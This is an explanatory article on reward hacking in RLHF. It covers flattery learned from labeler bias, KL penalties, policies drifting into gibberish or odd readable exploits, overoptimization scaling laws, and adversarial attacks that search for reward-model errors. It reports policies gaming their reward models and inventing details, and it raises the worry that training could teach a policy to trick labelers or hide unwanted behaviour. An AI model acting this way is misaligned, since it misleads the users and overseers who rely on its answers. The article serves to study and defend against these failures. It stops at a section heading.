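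If people prefer flattery 56% of the time, new labels move the reward model's score gap in favor of flattery toward 0.24 points. A reward model that started with no bias would acquire one. An exaggerated gap of 1 point would shrink, but only to 0.24. Flattery earns the policy more reward in either case, so more labels of the same kind can reduce the problem but not remove it.

Better labels could do more, and Sharma and colleagues suggest getting them by combining several people's judgments or helping labelers check answers. Voting helps only if each person is right more than half the time. If five people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. At 41.5%, the accuracy of Wen's readers in their worst setting, the majority would be right only 34% of the time, so adding raters would make the labels worse.

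A developer who reads a few samples will also notice gibberish more easily than persuasive errors. If one answer in ten is gibberish, somebody who reads 20 answers has an 88% chance of seeing at least one, and will recognize it instantly. Wen's readers accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers after spending three minutes on each. The team also tried automated detection with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes of this type had identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but this one performed at roughly chance level on these models.

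### Whether gibberish runs go unreported

The pattern may therefore be partly a selection effect. Developers would catch gibberish before releasing a product, and researchers may likewise stop a run that turns to gibberish, fix the settings and start again, with little reason to publish what happened. Runs that produce flattery look like successes, so researchers finish them, and other people find the flaw later.

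There is little evidence that developers' checks remove obvious exploits and leave persuasive errors. The closest is a remark by Wen and colleagues that developers can usually tell from a few samples that a model has learned to game its reward, and that persuasive errors may escape this check. They are judging from experience, and nobody seems to have published a count of abandoned runs. OpenAI's review before a launch includes long conversations between experts and the model, but that doesn't show how many exploits the review has to remove.

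Selective publication could make gibberish look rarer than it is, but researchers do publish embarrassing runs when the failure is their subject. Wen and colleagues, for example, cite a 2017 summarizer that learned to write barely readable text because its reward counted overlapping words. More importantly, Singhal and colleagues trained policies against fixed reward models, without anyone reading and relabeling samples during training, and most of those policies learned to write longer answers. Selective publication can't explain why those runs moved toward readable exploits. Logs of samples from runs that laboratories stopped early would show directly how often gibberish appears.

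### Gleave and Greenblatt on correction during training

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Adam Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt argued online about whether human correction can keep up with a policy that exploits its reward model. Gleave heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another research nonprofit. FAR.AI had set out the worry in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for making an advanced system safe use a second network to train or check it, which in RLHF is the reward model. If the second network has exploitable errors, training rewards the main system for finding them.

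The article argues that such errors are normal in machine learning. Its most striking example is the Go program KataGo. Gleave and others trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The article acknowledges that people can correct a reward model while training continues, but warns of a serious risk that the policy will exploit the reward model faster than they can respond, or learn to trick them instead.

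Greenblatt replied that a reward model only has to be right, on average, about the text that the current policy writes, not about every possible text. People compare fresh samples, the reward model improves on that kind of text, the policy changes a little, and the cycle repeats. A determined search could find bad errors at any point, but ordinary training doesn't run that search, and Greenblatt counted the KL penalty as a further restraint. On this view, a fragile reward model only lowers sample efficiency, meaning the developer has to pay for more human labels to get a given improvement.

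Gleave came to accept much of this for ordinary RLHF. At worst, he wrote, the policy would move from one exploit to another and end up useless but probably not very dangerous. His remaining disagreement was partly about how many corrections labelers would have to make. If corrections generalize, labelers deal with each kind of error once, but otherwise they might have to deal with each combination separately. With 20 features that an exploit may or may not have, that is the difference between about 20 corrections and about a million. Image classifiers and language models had remained vulnerable even after developers trained them on large numbers of known attacks, and Gleave saw no reason why RLHF would do better.

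Greenblatt answered that RLHF already worked with affordable amounts of feedback and seemed to need less as models grew. He also thought that reward model failures would appear early and do little harm, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to fix them. Gleave was less sure that early failures would be harmless, because correcting an unwanted behavior after training has rewarded it might remove the behavior or might teach the policy to hide it better. He suggested that after people label the policy's new answers, the developer could return the policy to an earlier version and retrain it with the improved reward model, so that it doesn't build on earlier mistakes.

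Gleave and Greenblatt were closer to agreeing on a limit of the scheme. Gleave's outline of Greenblatt's argument included the condition that the human can't be fooled, and Gleave later noted that correction stops working when answers become too complex for people to judge.

### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the cycle that Greenblatt described and compared ways of organizing it. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a separate reward model with 7 billion stood in for the human labelers. In each of four rounds, this larger model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The team then trained a new reward model and used PPO to optimize a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

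The KL penalty had almost no effect in these runs, because with β = 0.0001 a divergence of 200 nats lowers the reward by only 0.02 points. In the first round, the large reward model's scores dropped sharply beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round they stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between them and the small reward model's scores had narrowed.

Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But using only the latest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse, which the KL penalty had been too weak to do. Those labels were no more numerous than in the first round, so much of the benefit must have come from collecting them near the current policy. This is good evidence for Greenblatt's central claim, at least for small models.

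Gleave's doubts also found some support. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained whatever the team tried. The most reliable method was to return the policy to its fine-tuned starting point before each round, which resembles Gleave's precaution. When the team instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average quality no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after long optimization, not to hidden misbehavior. Even so, it means that fresh labels can't always repair a policy once it has lost that variety.

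These runs can't show what happens to flattery, because the large model's verdicts were treated as correct by definition. If it had preferred flattering answers, the small reward models would have learned the same preference from its labels, and the gap between their scores and its own would still have closed.

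## What happens when the KL penalty is weakened or removed

If the KL penalty is what keeps exploits readable, a policy trained without one should start writing gibberish. Researchers have trained such policies since at least 2017 with several kinds of reward. Some wrote gibberish, some wrote odd but readable text, and some simply got better at the task.

### Sentiment training without a penalty

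Ziegler and colleagues borrowed the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others on generating music and dialogue. It combines two incentives, which a rearrangement of the definition separates:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

*H*(π) is the policy's entropy, which is high when its answers vary a lot and zero when it always gives the same answer. The first term therefore rewards variety, and the second rewards text that is likely under the reference model.

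The team tested what each half does in an experiment with an artificial reward. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and used its log-odds for "positive" as the reward. The policy, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on a large collection of books, continued book excerpts by 24 tokens. With the penalty, it mostly wrote cheerful sentences that fitted the scene.

Without the penalty, the policy gave nearly the same answer to every excerpt: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Adding back only the first half of the penalty, an entropy bonus, made the answers a little more varied, but they were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly" and fragments of words. Both policies reached an average score of about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance that the text was positive, according to the classifier.

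This is the most direct evidence for the textbook explanation. Rewarding variety didn't keep the text readable, so the second half of the penalty must be what does. The result also shows that a fluent starting point isn't always enough, because this policy began by generating fluent fiction and policy gradient training still led it to gibberish. It probably got there through a series of small increases in reward. "Love" and "easily" are common words that can raise a sentiment score on their own, so each extra one increases the reward immediately.

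Gibberish was unusually likely to earn a high reward in this experiment because the classifier had learned only to sort real reviews by sentiment and had never been taught to mark down ungrammatical text. A reward model trained on people's choices learns at least a little about grammar whenever they prefer another answer to a clumsy one.

The continuations were also short, which keeps the total KL penalty on gibberish low. Suppose a gibberish string adds 5 nats per token, half as much as the Starling string did, for a total of 120 nats over 24 tokens. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 12 points, more than the string's score of 8. At β = 0.03, which the team used for one of its summarization tasks, the penalty would be 3.6 points. The optimal policy would then write the gibberish unless some readable policy could score more than 4.4 points after its own penalty.

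For the sentiment task, the team adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per step, to hold the KL divergence near a target of 10 nats. It did this because runs with the same β and different random seeds had sometimes ended at quite different divergences. A policy held to 10 nats could write the 120-nat string in only about 8.5% of its answers, and it would then have no KL left for making the other answers more cheerful.

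### A bug that reversed the reward

While reorganizing their code, the same team accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what labelers liked least. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it finished.

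Ziegler and colleagues remark that flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". This seems backwards at first. The normal objective is *r* − β KL. Flipping only *r* gives −*r* − β KL, which still includes the penalty and should lead to fluent, unpleasant text. Flipping both terms gives −*r* + β KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from natural language.

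The remark makes sense if "the reward" means the combined score that PPO receives, *r* − β KL. Flipping the sign of that score gives −*r* + β KL. Flipping the sign of the penalty as well gives −*r* − β KL, which matches the team's description of a model that optimized for negative sentiment "while still regularizing towards natural language".

A single flip would have been worse than having no penalty at all. Under −*r* + β KL, a policy that always writes the same string gets β times the string's *L* from the KL term. For 24 tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, *L* is about 260 nats, which adds 26 points at β = 0.1. The objective would reward gibberish for being improbable, even if the reward model made no mistakes. The expected incoherence therefore isn't evidence about exploits, and the team describes it as what would usually happen, not as the result of a particular run.

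The run that did happen is better evidence. It shows that an intact penalty keeps text fluent even when the reward pushes hard toward the worst content available. The penalty depends on how probable the text is under the reference model, which had evidently been trained on enough explicit fiction to keep the penalty on such text low.

### Word overlap as a reward

Summarization researchers had encountered unreadable text before there were learned reward models. The 2017 summarizer that learned to write barely readable text was trained with no KL penalty on ROUGE, the field's standard automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Ziegler and colleagues quote its developers, Romain Paulus and others, who concluded that optimizing such a measure with reinforcement learning "can be detrimental to the model quality".

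Stiennon and colleagues later optimized ROUGE without reinforcement learning. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score (best-of-*n*). The summaries improved less, and began to get worse sooner, than when the team chose them with a learned reward model. But the supervised model had written every candidate, so the method was unlikely to find word salad. Its KL divergence from that model is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or only 6.6 nats for *n* = 2,048. ROUGE is equally insensitive to grammar in both cases, so the amount of optimization and the source of the candidates probably explain much of the difference, though the two teams also used different models and texts.

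### Summaries under a range of penalties

In their main experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train summarizers of Reddit posts against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty coefficient β. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written, and the team plotted how often labelers preferred the policy's summaries against how often the reward model predicted they would.

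With a strong penalty, both the reward model's predicted preference and people's actual preference for the policies' summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference leveled off and then fell. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, and people liked the summaries less as the reward model's scores rose.

The paper's appendix prints summaries from the policy with the largest KL divergence, 250 nats. For a post about a landlord who hasn't repaired a broken fridge in a month, the policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It adds that this is "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally thoght wise", swears at the landlord's behavior and ends "pls halp". The other summaries follow much the same template, misspellings included, with an employee,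 a roommate or a girlfriend in place of the landlord.

These summaries are odd but readable. Stiennon and colleagues call them long, low in quality and "full of idiosyncrasies", but say they still give the rough gist of the post. Sometimes they invent details, as when the summary of the fridge post includes a compromise offer that the reference summary doesn't mention. A reader would still take them for summaries, if bad ones, unlike "These These These", which nobody would take for a continuation of a novel.

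These summaries are closer to gibberish in perplexity than they look, though. A policy's KL divergence can't exceed the average *L* of its answers, because entropy is never negative. The summaries are around 50 tokens long, so 250 nats means at least 5 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 150 under the supervised model. That is roughly half the *L* per token of the Starling string. The KL penalty measures readability only loosely, because a language model gives low probability to a misspelling or a missing "the" that a person can easily read past.

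The strange style plausibly came from what the reward model had learned. Across the models the team tested, people's overall ratings closely followed coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary included. The policy had to keep its summaries under 48 tokens, and dropping small words leaves room for more content. A test of other reward models may help explain the plea for help at the end. When the team added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3% of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter one did so 74.5% of the time. Those reward models were later than the one behind the strange summaries, so the link is only likely.

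Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was trained on people's choices between summaries of the same post, so a high score required some connection to the post. The sentiment classifier didn't require one. This difference may explain why the summarizer wrote about landlords and fridges while the other policy gave the same answer to everything. However, the summarizer still had a weak penalty, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

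The team's data also show a limit on how much the penalty can improve quality. The team measured how often people preferred whichever of two summaries had the higher probability under a supervised model. People did so 58.7% of the time for summaries from a small supervised policy, but 48.0% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from a policy already trained with human feedback. For the second group, probability under the reference model no longer indicated which summary was better, although it would still have ruled out the really strange ones.

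### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Human comparisons are too expensive to trace this curve with in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, whose scores defined which answers were good. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

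The team set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all of these runs. With *d* for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data (the paper calls them α and β, but β here is already the penalty weight). The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

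By this formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting level at *d* = e^(*a*/*b*). The second distance is *e* times the first, so a policy loses its whole gain once its KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. If *a* is three times *b*, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 55 nats and the gain is gone by 403. Larger proxy models had a smaller *b* and almost the same *a*, so their peaks came later and were higher. The formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

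For best-of-*n*, the fitted curve was *d*(*a* − *b d*), and the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks. Best-of-*n* also needed much less KL divergence than reinforcement learning for the same improvement. The team concludes that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

They then added the penalty, with policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. Without a penalty, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so over a long run the gold score rose to its peak and then fell. With a penalty, *d* settled at a smaller value, which affected the gold score like stopping an unpenalized run early.

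The penalty did raise the *proxy* score at a given KL divergence, but it didn't make the answers better. One reason may be that, as Gao and colleagues point out, some changes to the policy increase KL without affecting the proxy score or the quality of the answers. A penalty discourages those changes, so more of the remaining divergence goes toward raising the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues' result is the best evidence that the KL penalty sets how far a policy moves along the curve of gold score against KL, without shifting the curve. They warn that the result could depend heavily on training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL, and they don't know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. A drop in gold score also doesn't show whether the policy is producing padding or word salad, since both lower it. Their example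 of a proxy failing on unfamiliar text is a readable one, in which longer answers were always better in the training data and the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

The formula also predicts that if a developer divides the distance *d* into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the final gold score rises by *b d* log *k*, provided *a* and *b* stay constant. The peak moves to *k* times the distance, or *k*² times the KL divergence, so four rounds would allow sixteen times as much KL divergence before the score peaks. The four rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran prevented the collapse, but improvement slowed after about the third, so *a* and *b* probably don't stay constant.

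*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. A simpler curve, quadratic in *d*, fitted about as well. Quality can therefore rise and then fall with distance even when training doesn't search for an evaluator's mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but gave no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of data.

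In the DPO study, smaller models and models that could move only a little from the reference model relied more on simple features such as length. A tight KL limit may therefore steer a policy toward exploits that require little divergence from the reference model, and longer answers are among those that require the least.

### The penalty in practice

Developers choose β mostly by trial. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes picking the coefficient in an ad hoc way to reach a KL range that seemed reasonable. Most runs used 0.02. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared human ratings across values of β and found poor results at both 0 and 2, with the best between 0.01 and 0.02. The results at 0 were poor even though training also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, which should itself help keep the model's language normal.

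The result at β = 2 is poor because a one-point advantage in reward then multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving an answer by only 1.65, so training changes very little. The poor result at β = 0 fits the early-stopping account, since a run of fixed length with no penalty may go too far. It would also fit a slide into gibberish, and average ratings can't distinguish the two explanations.

The KL penalty is weak at the values of β that worked best. At β = 0.02, one point of reward offsets 50 nats, so the strange summaries at 250 nats would need a reward advantage of 5 points. That is large for a reward model whose scores predict preferences, since it implies 99.3% confidence, but it is possible under heavy optimization.

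### Drift that no reward pays for

Many recent recipes drop the KL penalty when a program can check the answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples, whose developers wanted to let the policy move further from its starting point. Kimi's developers kept the penalty to keep training stable.

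Policies trained this way sometimes write reasoning that is hard to read. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that its R1-Zero model mixed languages in the reasoning it wrote before answering. DeepSeek had trained the model by reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for correct final answers and the right format.

R1-Zero's mixed-language reasoning has a different cause from an exploit, though it can look like a step toward gibberish. The sentiment policy wrote "easily easily easily" because the classifier scored those words highly. R1-Zero's answers were checked by a program that compares only the final answer with the correct one, so translating its mixed passages into plain English would leave the reward unchanged, provided the answer and the format stayed the same. The reward can favor mixed-language reasoning only if it leads to correct answers more often, in which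 case the policy has learned something useful rather than an exploit.

OpenAI could have tested the goblins by rewriting a passage without them and scoring it again. The same test can also distinguish drift from exploitation. If the score stays the same without the oddity, the oddity did not raise the reward, and the policy acquired it in some other way.

Two processes could produce such drift. One is chance, because in each batch of samples some irrelevant feature will happen to correlate with high scores. In the length example, with 64 prompts per update, this chance correlation was around ±0.05. Its sign varies from update to update, so after 1,000 updates the effects add up to about 0.05 × √1,000, or 1.6, whereas a feature with a real correlation of 0.05 would have accumulated 50. Chance alone therefore changes a model's style slowly.

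The other process is a side effect of learning something else. All of a network's behavior depends on the same parameters, so an update that improves arithmetic may also shift the probability of switching language. Such shifts can continue in one direction, as when the goblins spread to prompts that the Nerdy reward never covered. A KL penalty would oppose both kinds of drift, and more strongly the further the model moved from the reference model. Without it, only the need to reach correct answers limits how strange the reasoning can become, and reasoning that is unpleasant for people to read can still be useful to the model.

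No evaluator rates the text from this kind of drift highly, so it isn't adversarial gibberish. Unreadable output from a run without a KL penalty therefore isn't enough to show that the policy has found a flaw in its reward.

### Gradient regularization as an alternative

Ackermann and colleagues look for a way to prevent exploits without keeping the policy close to its starting point. They argue that reward hacking often takes the policy to a sharp peak in the score. For example, an LLM judge might give full marks to a wrong answer with one particular arrangement of brackets, but a lower mark if the arrangement changes slightly. True quality seldom changes that abruptly between similar answers, so a sharp peak is a sign that the evaluator is wrong there.

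Their method, gradient regularization, steers training toward flatter regions. With *J* now standing for the average score alone, it maximizes

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

The second term is the squared length of the policy gradient, which is large where small changes to the parameters change the score a lot. To estimate how to reduce it, the algorithm takes a small step along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the results. It reuses the same sampled answers, so the extra computation added only about 0.09 seconds to training steps that took more than 7 seconds.

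The team proves that flat peaks are associated with accurate proxy rewards, but the proof assumes that answers vary continuously and that true quality changes smoothly with them. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

They compared the method with a KL penalty and with no restraint, on small Qwen 2.5 models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the reward came from a reward model, and the table gives the share of answers that GPT-4.1 nano judged better than a reference answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the reward came from either a rule-based check or an LLM judge that could see the correct answer and scored from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of correct answers.

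| Task and reward | Policy parameters | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
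| GSM8K, rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The GSM8K results isolate the effect of the reward. With the rule-based check, removing the KL penalty did not harm the larger policy and helped the smaller one, which gives developers a good reason to drop it. With the LLM judge, the larger policy fell from 37.5% correct to 1.9% without the penalty, despite learning the same task from the same starting point. In such runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy collapsed, and policies filled their answers with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags.

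Brackets and tags don't belong in the solution to an arithmetic problem, so they are closer to gibberish than padding or flattery are. But they are common in the web pages and code that language models train on, so a policy can easily sample them. A KL penalty prevented the worst of the collapse, and gradient regularization did the same with better accuracy and no KL penalty.

Even the rule-based reward could be exploited, because it gave separate points for the right format, which is easier to learn than arithmetic. Without regularization, the smaller policy optimized format and gave fewer correct answers. Gradient regularization led to slightly worse formatting but more correct answers.

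The AlpacaFarm results are evidence that the KL penalty does more than early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped runs early according to their win rate, so a policy trained without the penalty didn't have to go past its best point. The penalized policies still did better, by 4 to 9 percentage points. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found, perhaps because the algorithms differed. Ackermann and colleagues made one plain policy-gradient update per batch, without PPO's limit on the size of each change, so the explicit penalty may have mattered more.

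Another of their experiments varied the reference model. In a method called reference resets, the penalty measures divergence from a recent copy of the policy, which training replaces at regular intervals. The optimal policy after one interval is proportional to π_ref exp(*r*/β). That policy becomes the new reference, so the optimum after two intervals is proportional to π_ref exp(2*r*/β). After *i* intervals, the optimum is the same as under a single penalty with weight β/*i*. If only the optimum mattered, resets would be the same as a weaker penalty.

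On Reddit summaries, with a large reward model acting as the gold standard, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed value of β did as well. Resets made no difference for the largest Qwen model in that test, which stayed at about 82%. The gradient's length, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error all fell together late in each interval between resets, which the team takes as support for its theory. The experiment shows at least that two procedures with the same optimal policy can produce policies of very different quality, so the path of training matters as well as the penalty.

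Gradient regularization may be less useful against fluent exploits. A padded answer stays padded if a few words change, so rewarding length creates a broad plateau in the reward rather than a sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor regions that are flat but wrong, though they didn't observe this. Their AlpacaFarm test would have had trouble detecting it because GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. If GPT-4.1 nano overrates long answers, the reward model learns the same error and the judge counts it as a success. The paper's ICML 2026 listing is titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but "mitigates", the verb in the other version, fits the evidence better.

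### Distance and kind of error

The KL penalty mainly controls how far a policy moves from the reference model. It affects the kind of error indirectly, because gibberish is farther from the reference model than most readable exploits are. A policy limited to 10 nats of KL can give longer answers, more compliments and more confident claims, but it can't regularly write a string that requires 120 nats. This protection is weaker for shorter answers and smaller values of β.

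Without the KL penalty, the policy is free to write gibberish, but whether it does depends on the reward. The sentiment classifier gave higher scores to text with more cheerful words, and the policy stopped writing grammatically. The small LLM judge scored brackets and tags highly, so the policy produced those. The rule-based check gave no points for junk, and the policy learned arithmetic. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded length alone with no penalty, the answers apparently stayed readable. So without a penalty, the policy seems to move away from fluent text when each step away raises the reward, and otherwise it mostly stays where it started.

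No experiment here varies both the penalty and the reward while measuring how readable the text is. Ackermann and colleagues come closest, but they describe the exploits in one sentence and report accuracy. To find out how much of the readability in ordinary RLHF comes from the penalty, one could train the same policy against the same human-preference reward model at several values of β, down to zero, and have people judge how readable the answers are. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries suggest that the text would become ugly well before it became meaningless.

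## Reinforcement learning that does find gibberish

The sentiment policy drifted into gibberish when trained against a classifier that had never learned to penalize bad grammar. Two later projects also produced gibberish against much stronger reward models, which had been trained on preferences between whole answers. Both used reinforcement learning with scores as the only feedback, but one changed what was rewarded and the other changed the text that the reward model received.

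### A reward for disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues wanted to find a reward model's errors automatically and add them to its training data. They first checked how many errors ordinary training reveals if it runs too long. Following Gao and colleagues' design, they took a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on its labels. They then optimized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against one of these smaller models. Quality peaked after 50 steps, and they continued training to step 150.

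The overoptimized policy found few errors in the trained reward model. On 128 prompts, an answer counted as a successful attack if the trained model scored it above a comparison answer while the gold model scored it below. This happened 8.3% of the time on training prompts and 7.6% on new ones. Two nearly equal answers can meet that test by chance, so a stricter test required the answer to score above average on the trained model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. Only 2.9% of answers passed on training prompts and 1.3% on new ones. The policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

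The team's own method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. One is the target, with score *r*₁, and the other is a second opinion, with score *r*₂. In this experiment they had learned from the same data in a different order. The policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda\, r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *T* is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's answers to the same prompt, and *C* is a constant large enough to make the lower line always the worse outcome. The team set λ between 8 and 12 and rescaled both reward models to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

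With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while a good answer that scores 2 on both gets −18. The policy therefore gets the most reward by writing text that the second model scores very low, as long as the target still scores it above average. The team sampled four answers per prompt and kept the one on which the two models disagreed most. On the strict test, these answers succeeded for 92.9% of the training prompts and all of the new prompts. With equal weights on the two models, the rate on training prompts fell to 16.4%, and without the threshold *T* it fell to zero.

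This reward also penalizes the usual readable exploits. If padding adds half a point on both reward models, it lowers the adversarial reward by 4.5 points. The policy can still gain from errors peculiar to the target. Any damage to the text that lowers only the second model's score also adds to the reward, so the policy can get from fluent prose to junk in small steps, each of them rewarded. It started from the same fluent model as the overoptimized policy, so a fluent start alone doesn't rule out junk. The adversarial objective as written also has no KL term, unlike the team's formula for ordinary RLHF, and that may account for part of the difference.

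### What broke three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three of the top reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, judged 50 pairs per method. An attack now succeeded if the reward model preferred its answer and the human judge preferred the other one.

| Reward model | What it overrated | Adv-RM success | Overoptimized policy |
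|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Nonsense in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The rates in the last column are lower than they may look, given that the reward models in the InstructGPT project mispredicted their own labelers' choices about 28% of the time on ordinary answers. Judges in this experiment could also call a tie, which lowers the rates a little, but policies trained three times too long still didn't produce noticeably more errors than a reward model makes on ordinary answers.

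Only one of the three exploits contains gibberish. The other two, a repeated prompt and an answer without punctuation, are readable. The attacks also hardly transferred between models. Those on the Skywork model worked weakly on others, and those on either of the two Nemotron models didn't work on the other at all. Length and flattery raise the scores of many reward models, whereas each of these errors seems specific to one model. This is partly because the method searches for responses on which reward models disagree.

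Llama 405B, used as a judge, counted only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as successes, while people counted 83%. An attack counted only if the judge preferred the other answer in both orders of presentation, which makes the 24% conservative, but the team also suspects that the attacks fooled the judge.

### Retraining on the exploits

Adv-RM pairs each adversarial answer with an above-average answer from the starting model. This needs no new human labels, because the adversarial answer is almost certainly the worse of the two. The team added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack stopped working.

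Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. Their best quality rose only slightly, so the gain was mostly in stability. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks are so similar. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

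Adv-RM misses errors that its two reward models share. If both overrate flattery, a flattering answer causes no disagreement and never enters the training data. Disagreement is a useful sign of low quality only when it is extreme. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among adversarial ones.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Bukharin's team didn't test the retrained models against standard token-level attacks. Tamber's team ran such attacks on reward models built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each attack started with an answer people had rejected and edited it, scoring 256 candidates at each step, until the edited answer outscored the preferred one or 512 steps had passed. They then repeated the attacks on a reward model trained to resist several kinds of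 manipulation at once.

| Type of edit | Ordinary reward model: success, average steps | Retrained reward model: success, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, repeated and reordered words | 93.3%, 98 | 62.7%, 276 |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3%, 94 | 64.7%, 272 |
| Swaps that a language model finds plausible in context | 99.3%, 49 | 97.0%, 83 |

Retraining slowed the attacks but didn't stop them. In ordinary RLHF at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, policies trained against the retrained reward models stayed closer to the reference model per token, and an LLM judge preferred their answers, by about 46% to 43% and 46% to 39% respectively. This suggests that reinforcement learning had been using some of the errors that the retraining removed. It's unclear which ones, because the retraining covered inserted sentences and small numerical disturbances as well as token edits.

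### Scrambled tokens

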